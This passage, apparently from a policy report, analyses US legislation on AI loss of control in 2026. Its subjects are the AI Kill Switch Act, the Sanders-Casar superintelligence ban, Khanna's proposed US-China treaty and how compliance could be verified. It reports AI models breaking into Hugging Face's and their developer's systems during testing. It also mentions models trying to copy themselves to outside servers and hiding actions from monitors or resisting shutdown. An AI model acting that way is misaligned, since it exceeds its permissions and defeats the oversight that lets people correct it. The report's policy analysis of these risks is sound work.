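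Yang's first recommendation was to base policy on evidence of conduct, not ancestry. That standard is easier to apply to distillation than to theft by employees, because investigators can start from fraudulent accounts and patterns of use. Laboratories trying to prevent another theft like Linwei Ding's could watch for unusual file copying by anyone, or they could watch Chinese employees more closely, which would put thousands of innocent people under suspicion and still miss thieves of other nationalities.

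## The AI Kill Switch Act and escaped AI as a homeland threat

The inquiry into Chinese models concerned the danger from people who steal, copy or spy. By then, some members of Congress were also asking about danger from the AI itself, and in July 2026 an American company gave them an example. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican, responded with a bill that would write the loss-of-control argument into homeland security law.

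### Two meetings before the breach

On 16 April 2026, the day the Select Committee heard testimony on Chinese copying, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". According to a news account reproduced by Rep. Min's office, Mark Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected key security concerns. Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did not think AI was "going to kill us" but wanted serious federal money for safety research. Neither reported answer addressed Crane's question of whether the race itself created the danger.

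At a House cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on 4 June, members spoke mostly of AI as a weapon used by people, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). The chair, Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, described a Chinese state hacker using a model that finds software flaws faster than any human team. He asked how to regulate AI without hindering America in an "arms race" with China. He mentioned Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, only in passing while discussing government surveillance.

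Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, came closer to treating AI as the source of the harm. She imagined an autonomous system that guards a city's water supply, wrongly decides that the supply is compromised, and shuts off access. When she asked who would be responsible, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said he did not know. Her example has no attacker, but the AI causes harm by mistake, not in pursuit of its own goal.

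Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought the country had been lucky with Mythos, because Anthropic warned the government and major companies before making it widely available. Large banks had told him that Mythos found thousands of weaknesses they had not known about. He said that nothing would stop another developer from selling such a model to the highest bidder, and asked whether vetting before release should be mandatory.

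### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). While the company was testing several models' hacking abilities, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI mainly blamed one research model and described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated it.

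OpenAI also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI apparently could have stopped the test at that point. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

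Members of both parties wrote to OpenAI. In a letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing and questioned how rigorously the company secures and monitors its tests. In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation from the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that he called the company "reckless" for continuing to test. These members blamed OpenAI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 18 colleagues went further in a letter quoted by Common Dreams, calling advanced models themselves "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people". They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify in open hearings.

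### What the bill would require

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. The copy on Lieu's website, the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting date of 13 July. The breach therefore helps explain the timing of the bill's introduction, but not most of its text.

The bill covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system or a product containing it, offer it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. As computing gets cheaper, an equally capable system may cost less than $100 million to train and so fall outside the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this when updating the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment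 and every year after that.

The kill switch would have to let a covered company stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down entirely. The department would write the rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, as well as the risk that any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

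A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

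Only the clause on deaths and damage requires any harm. One of the bill's examples of loss of control is a system that alters its safety restrictions without authorization. Read literally, that example could include a coding agent that changes its own permissions to finish a job, so companies that run many agents might have to file many reports.

If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.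 The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not say when an order expires.

The act sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that had just reached the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

### Whether it would have covered the breach

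The breakout probably would not count as a covered incident, because such an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the models broke out during an internal evaluation. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had reached another company's servers. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined and does not require it to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI would have the stronger argument.

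Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second doubt, because the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the model. But the third-party test is part of the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI would meet it through its commercial models. The definition of a covered system depends only on training cost, so the research model could qualify if it cost enough to train, even if no customer ever used it.

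The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers have to provoke bad behaviour to find it, and a duty to report every failed test might discourage them from looking. But it also excludes most of the known cases. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office in August, cites similar hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models, which also took place during cybersecurity testing. A narrower exclusion could end when a system affects anyone outside the test. If that rule had been in force and the activity of 27 June had counted, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, nine days before the company told the public.

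The sponsors' other example also fits the bill poorly. The announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill also addresses the two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities led the Commerce Department to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. But the bill would let the department give an order only after a covered incident, and a dangerous ability is not an incident. Even a break-in at a bank might not qualify if the model was obeying a criminal's instructions, because the developer could still control the model despite having no control over the customer.

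### Objections, and where China comes in

Adam Thierer, like Woodward and Rogoyski, thought the models had done what they were told. In comments to Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he doubted that the government could use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. That worry applies more to testing standards than to an off switch, because a company gains little from being able to switch off its model more thoroughly than a rival can. Reason's complaint that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident does not fit the bill's drafting date.

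Thierer's fear that officials would misuse the power is harder to answer. The Secretary alone would decide whether an incident had occurred, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. In August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats complained that the administration was unpredictable and judged which models threaten security by opaque standards (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Lieu's bill would at least define the grounds for an order and require a report to Congress on each one.

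A shutdown order also has a technical limit, because a company can switch off only the computers it controls. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said in support of the bill that models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers. If one succeeded, a shutdown order to its developer would not stop the copy. The bill counts a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as loss of control, so an order could come before the copying, but only if somebody noticed the access in time.

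Neither the bill nor the sponsors' announcement mentions China, though backers quoted in the announcement alluded to national rivalry. Chaudhry called shutdown powers necessary "to guarantee American leadership in AI", and Beall said brakes would let American AI accelerate. The bill's definitions, reporting duty and shutdown power would work the same way without China. So would the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but H.R. 9917 goes further by letting a system's disobedience alone trigger an emergency power.

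The race argument comes mainly from the other side. President Trump has said he favours kill switches, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, but he has also warned that burdensome regulation could make America lose the technology race. Lieu responds that his bill would not slow the building of models, because it takes effect after a company has finished one. He is probably right about the switch itself, since Anthropic turned off two models for all users in June without a law requiring it to be able to. The burden on American companies would come from government orders to use the switch and would depend on how frequent those orders were.

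The bill also leaves a gap for Chinese models. Lieu says that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The bill might still cover a large American company that sells a product built on such a model, but that company could switch off only its own copy. The bill would therefore restrict American developers of closed models the most. Someone who accepts the loss-of-control argument has reason to want further measures.

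### Which agency, which remedy

Lieu wrote the bill as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act, and it went to the House Homeland Security Committee. The bill treats an AI that doesn't follow instructions much like the attacks and disasters that committee handles, with incident reports, emergency orders and inspections. Officials and legislators who approach the issue through other agencies have proposed different measures for the same models.

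| Agency | Measure | What the government would do, or has done |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Commerce, standards centre | Great American AI Act draft | Test models and write voluntary guidelines |
| Commerce, export controls | June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Require a licence before foreigners use a model |
| Treasury, with other departments | June 2026 executive order | Examine models before release if the company agrees |

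The Commerce draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents, so the two approaches overlap. The main difference is that the center studies models and advises, while the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model.

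Magaziner asked the witnesses at the June hearing which agency should do the vetting. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said the work needs expertise in testing and praised what the Commerce centre had built up. CISA has built up less, and Ramirez said at the same hearing that it was still trying to finish its first mandatory rule on reporting ordinary cyberattacks. H.R. 9917 would give CISA 90 days to write rules for AI systems that evade monitoring.

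Concern about civil liberties is another obstacle. In November, Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security, warning of "a much broader surveillance apparatus". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the letter and adds that Ramirez wants to chair the committee's oversight subcommittee. Members who distrust the department this much may hesitate to give it emergency powers over the country's main AI systems.

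As of 26 November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress does not, the bill dies and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then have more influence over the agenda than he had in July, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November.

### A committee for AI

Several senators want to stop dividing the subject among committees. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked on 9 September for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* links the request to a researcher who left Anthropic warning that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks later Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee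 on AI*, reports that Luján cited the July incidents and argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". He also cautioned Congress against assuming that every prediction about AI would come true.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had more leverage because he was withholding his endorsement in the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the new Democratic majority. He asked both for a plan on AI. His letter of 19 November, published by Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026), suggests a select committee and says Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement. It also calls the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election, so fear of AI was not his only motive. Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal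 think tank, also proposes one and focuses on AI that automates AI research.

Committee chairs have the most to lose from a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont did not immediately endorse the idea. Luján and Hickenlooper both wrote that the new committee would complement existing ones. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it may leave the new committee with little to do except hold hearings.

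Past efforts of this kind support the doubters. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended at least $32 billion in AI spending in 2024, and Congress has passed no major safeguards since. A new committee would differ from a working group mainly if it could write bills and send them to the floor, but Luján's letter did not define its jurisdiction. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence has this power, unlike the select committee on China. One precedent for a joint committee with such power is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both houses from 1946 until Congress abolished it in 1977. It built up expertise, but critics said it had come to promote the industry it oversaw.

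*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) instead proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members, modelled on those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A commission does not threaten any committee chair's jurisdiction. The 9/11 Commission led to a major reorganization of the intelligence agencies, but Congress largely ignored its advice to bring oversight of homeland security under one committee in each house.

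Senators had not decided by 4 December whether to create a committee, the Associated Press reported. House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own, which members would decide on when they adopt rules for the new Congress in January, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

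## The proposals for a US-China treaty and a ban on superintelligence

The AI Kill Switch Act would give American officials power over companies subject to American law, but it would do nothing if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system. The argument for a US-China agreement starts from that gap. Mark Beall suggested verifiable limits on superintelligence at the June 2025 hearing, where the idea got a few minutes of attention. In September 2026, Democrats on the House China committee held a hearing devoted to it. On the same day, two progressive lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States.

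### Khanna's first shadow hearing

Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat since January, has long been friendlier to talks with Beijing than most of his colleagues. According to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026), in 2024 he was the only committee member to vote against a stand-alone bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok, and he visited China in September 2025.

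The committee's official hearing that month dealt with import controls. On 23 September Khanna held a shadow hearing by video on a treaty. In announcing it, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) called for an agreement with China to "responsibly pace the development of AI" and to address shared risks such as loss of control.

Xi Jinping was due at the White House the next day, and all eleven Democrats on the committee urged President Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting. That request was much milder than Khanna's own position, since a member could sign it and still oppose any pause.

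Khanna's treaty would rest on five principles, which he restated in December according to the news agency IANS:

1. A global pause on recursive self-improvement.
2. A global pause on AGI.
3. Mandatory kill switches.
4. Mandatory audits.
5. Verification strong enough to ensure that Beijing keeps the rules.

It is not clear what level of AI capability would trigger the second pause. The published summary of an October opinion article by Khanna (2026), *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, refers to a global pause on superintelligence, but in December he spoke of AGI. He defines AGI as AI that "exceeds human capabilities", which is close to what most writers call superintelligence, so he may mean the same thing by both. Negotiators would have to agree on the threshold, because a pause on AI that only matches human abilities would start sooner and stop far more commercial work.

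### "Whether we win or we lose"

Khanna held a second shadow hearing in the first week of December, the week Jensen Huang testified about Nvidia. The witnesses were Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence; Ben Angel Chang, founding chief executive of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress. The Democrats had said they would ask about automated cyberattacks, weaknesses in frontier models, China's rapid progress and AGI. IANS reports Khanna's argument at length but none of the witnesses' testimony.

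Khanna said that "whether we win or we lose, those risks could not be greater". He argued that if China wins, its surveillance state will become the global norm and Americans will be unable to stop AI-assisted attacks on their infrastructure. If America wins without safeguards, he said, millions of people will lose their livelihoods, small groups will be able to develop biological weapons, and the companies will not regulate themselves.

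This combines the race argument with the case for limits. Khanna wants America to stay ahead partly so that it can regulate and tax AI, which he thinks it could not do if Chinese models became the default. Unlike a pause that America began alone, a pause that binds both countries is consistent with this because it would also preserve the American lead. Congress could also address many of the harms he expects from an American victory, such as lost jobs, without a treaty.

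He conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, and proposed three quicker steps. He said Beijing should stop its AI companies from automating cyberattacks, and both countries should restrict access to advanced AI models for biology and stop AGI "while we can".

Only the first two are narrower than the treaty, because the third repeats his pause on AGI. The first two would also be easier to check. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it helps with an attack, so the United States could check compliance without sending inspectors to China. Khanna also argued that China had its own reason to agree, because a collapse of critical infrastructure would hurt it as much as America. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a developer could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model.

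### Khanna's bill at home

Khanna also planned a domestic bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, and gave CNBC a summary in late September. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes the bill as a ban on models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

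That agency would license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before they released a model. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, and deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The bill also asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements with China and to use targeted export controls.

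Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety groups, not on what AI executives wanted. One of those groups was Bourgon's institute, so at least one of Khanna's December witnesses led an organization that had helped shape his proposals.

Two parts of the ban would be hard to draft. The leading models already write much of their developers' code, so Congress would have to decide how much of the research an AI must do before the ban applies. The criminal penalties could also apply to people who test models. Researchers often weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach, so the law would need to distinguish licensed experiments from reckless ones.

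### The Sanders-Casar bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced but less capable systems, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

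The sponsors narrowed the ban before they introduced it. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, the ban would have covered AGI as well. The ban described in the 23 September press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains.

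Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Testing for that capability directly would mean taking the risk the ban is meant to prevent, so officials would have to infer it from lesser capabilities.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover AI systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold that the new department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. On that description, a company could not retrain an existing covered model even to fix a safety flaw. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

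After that, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the company would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, and get approval before each release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

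Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction. Sanders said the penalties follow those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrict supported it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Such endorsements show that some insiders are seriously afraid, but they don't show how many are.

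The vaguest part of the bill may be its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, which include the ability to help design biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. The sponsors' press release does say that AI models have already hacked into computers, created new viruses and automated AI research. It also says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that fixing a system would come before banning it, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a model's ability to deceive.

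### What 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cover

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips wait for data and for each other, so suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Then

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours.

About 3,200 H200 chips could do this work in 90 days. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $17 million. The other bills can be compared using the same assumptions.

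| Bill | Threshold | H200 chips for a 90-day run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 3,200 | $17 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing | 18,500 | $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 32,000 | $170 million |

Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal also chose 10<sup>26</sup> for their bill on testing advanced AI, and Congress has published the bill's text.

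The Sanders-Casar threshold therefore covers every frontier model in 2026 and many models well behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so the pause would stop work even on models that need no more training computation than one from three years earlier. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The pause would leave released models in service, but it would stop their developers from updating them.

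The threshold would also miss some capable models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, which Gregory Allen judged to match the best American systems of mid-2024. On the assumptions above, that is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half the threshold. The secretary could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more small developers.

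### How anyone would know

A treaty would need the same kind of threshold, along with a way to detect violations in another country. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is an encouraging precedent, because it let each side station inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

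Nuclear inspectors look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which bombs depend on and few facilities can make. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Each government would declare its chips and large data centres. The other would compare the declarations with sales records, search for undeclared sites by their power supply and cooling equipment, and send inspectors to count chips and examine records of what the chips had run. Timing checks could help confirm where chips were between visits. Each of Khanna's first four principles would then need its own evidence.

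| Principle | What an inspector could check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on self-improving AI | Research records and the use of computing power | Hard to tell from ordinary software work |
| Pause on AGI | Size of training runs, tests of finished models | No agreed test, and the computing needed falls each year |
| Kill switches | A live shutdown drill | No effect on downloaded copies of open-weight models |
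| Audits | Auditors' access to laboratories | Each side must trust the other's auditors or admit its own |

The threshold affects how a treaty could be enforced. A site with 100,000 H200 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and is hard to hide. A 3,200-chip site needs about 4.5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. Satellites could not pick out such sites, so a treaty with the Sanders-Casar threshold would depend on chip records and inspectors. A much higher threshold would be easier to police but would permit more dangerous work.

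Chip records also miss smuggled chips. Beall thought 100,000 had reached China in 2024. If those chips were as fast as the H200 and in one place, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days. Huawei's chips would never appear in Nvidia's sales records, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. A small site with 750 H200 chips, roughly the number at which the Commerce Department's data-centre rule begins, could complete the run in a little over a year. Algorithms also keep improving. After four years of improvement at the slowest rate Barnett cites, 40 of these chips could complete the run in 90 days.

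Self-improvement is the hardest to verify because it can happen within a research team's daily work. Inspectors would have to see experiments, code and internal messages, which are the secrets that Moolenaar's committee accuses China of stealing. Khanna's domestic bill avoids this problem by having auditors report to an American agency. Under a treaty, each government would have to be convinced that the other's auditors were honest.

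### Whether a pause would help the cheater

Opponents doubt that China would comply. Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that Beijing would probably ignore the rules and that a domestic ban would leave America exposed while companies like DeepSeek kept improving. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also doubted that China would follow American limits.

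Casar answered that an American pause would show Beijing that Washington was serious about a deal, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He said it would also slow Chinese developers, because they train their models on American ones.

The second answer is partly right, since a pause would deprive Chinese laboratories of new American models to copy. But a pause longer than the American lead of about seven months would let them catch up with existing American models and then continue their own research. The Sanders-Casar pause has no fixed end, and new federal rules can take years. For example, CISA has not finished the rule on reporting cyberattacks that Congress ordered in 2022.

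The case for a joint pause is stronger, and a pause can work without perfect verification. In Roussel and colleagues' simplified case, keeping the pause was better than cheating once *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, exceeded about 2.3. Suppose monitors detect cheating half the time, early enough for both sides to resume the race as equals with the same 15 per cent risk. Cheating is then worth about 0.64 − 0.15*C*, and the threshold for *C* falls to about 0.9. The calculation leaves out how states would behave if they distrusted the monitors or thought catastrophe very unlikely.

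Heads of leading laboratories have described their own choice similarly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A bill summary from *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites both statements as support for stopping, but each is equally an argument against stopping alone. Amodei's company would also benefit if its rivals slowed down.

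Some people who take the danger seriously rejected the bill for that reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, responded to the 3 September version in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants an enforceable deal with China, told Roll Call that a "more measured approach is necessary".

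Others oppose the proposals on principle. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and a colleague object that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. The power to charter companies, seize technology and jail executives would be very broad, and a department hostile to one company could misuse it. Raus thinks existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft are enough. Those laws can punish a company after a break-in, but they are of little use against a disaster that leaves nobody alive to enforce them.

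President Trump prefers voluntary promises and competition. On 14 September he dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX", and later that month he signed the White House accord with six technology executives. Casar objected that no other industry is allowed to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. The accord is also limited as an alternative to a treaty because it includes no commitments from Chinese companies.

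### Trump and Xi

Trump met Xi twice in 2026, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and in Washington in late September. Neither meeting led to binding limits on AI. In a statement the day before the September meeting, Khanna called for "basic inspections and safety standards", much less than a pause, and in December he was still asking for binding limits.

Congress had little influence over either proposal. The day before the May summit, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) that the administration had neither consulted Congress nor said publicly what it wanted from China.

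At the United Nations two days before Xi's visit, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He was using the word as a new name for all AI, so he may not want the kind of system Sanders would ban, but he does oppose international limits. The day after Trump's remarks, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and asked governments to agree on safety rules.

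According to Forkast, all 20 members of the G20, including the United States and China, endorsed principles on 1 and 2 September that advise against new regulators specifically for AI. Sanders and Casar announced their new department on 3 September. The nearest thing to a precedent for Khanna's treaty is an agreement Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, with no provision for verification, that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

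### After the November elections

The Sanders-Casar bills will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Khanna could then call official hearings if the House renews the China committee and Democratic leaders make him its chairman. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda on "day 1".

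The Associated Press reports no clear consensus among Democrats on which ideas could become law, and lists audits, incident reports and kill switches among the leading proposals. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March legislative framework. That framework covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, and a treaty on superintelligence falls outside those subjects.

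A formal treaty must start with the president and needs 67 votes in the Senate, as many as a veto override. Even united Democrats would need about 11 Republicans. Without Trump's cooperation, Congress can still take useful steps, such as holding hearings and attaching reporting requirements to spending bills, but it would have to override his likely veto to force a pause on American companies.

Public opinion might change some votes. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt frontier AI development. In 1983 the freeze movement got a non-binding resolution through the House over Ronald Reagan's opposition. Reagan continued his arms build-up, and four years later signed the missile treaty that put American inspectors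 outside a Soviet factory. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to the treaty.

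## How China's own legislature and planners treat advanced AI

Khanna's treaty would require the Chinese government to accept limits on AI, while the race argument depends on the claim that the same government is trying to build AGI first. American legislators have relied mostly on American witnesses when debating both points. Chinese laws, plans and official remarks are more direct evidence, although officials choose what to publish and can keep military work secret.

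### What the National People's Congress decides

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets for about a week each March. In 2026 it approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic and social policy until 2030, by 2,758 votes to one with two abstentions, according to Changhao Wei (2026), an issue of the newsletter NPC Observer. The Supreme People's Court's annual report drew the most opposition, with 44 votes against. Party leaders approve such texts before deputies see them, so the votes are poor evidence of what deputies think.

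A much smaller Standing Committee does most of the lawmaking between sessions. Its chairman, Zhao (2026), told deputies in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* that in 2025 it had considered 40 drafts and adopted 24, including six new laws. He said it worked under the "centralized, unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. Its 2026 legislative plan also requires it to report major questions in lawmaking to the Party leadership and ask for instructions.

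Individual deputies have few of the means American legislators use to keep a bill under consideration. They submitted 268 bills in 2025, which the NPC's special committees reviewed. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao Wei found no meaningful news of the proposed AI law in the committees' reports.

China has no AI law, but its regulators can set binding rules for AI developers without a vote in the National People's Congress. Government departments issued the 2023 rules on generative AI this way.

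### An AI law that stays in preparation

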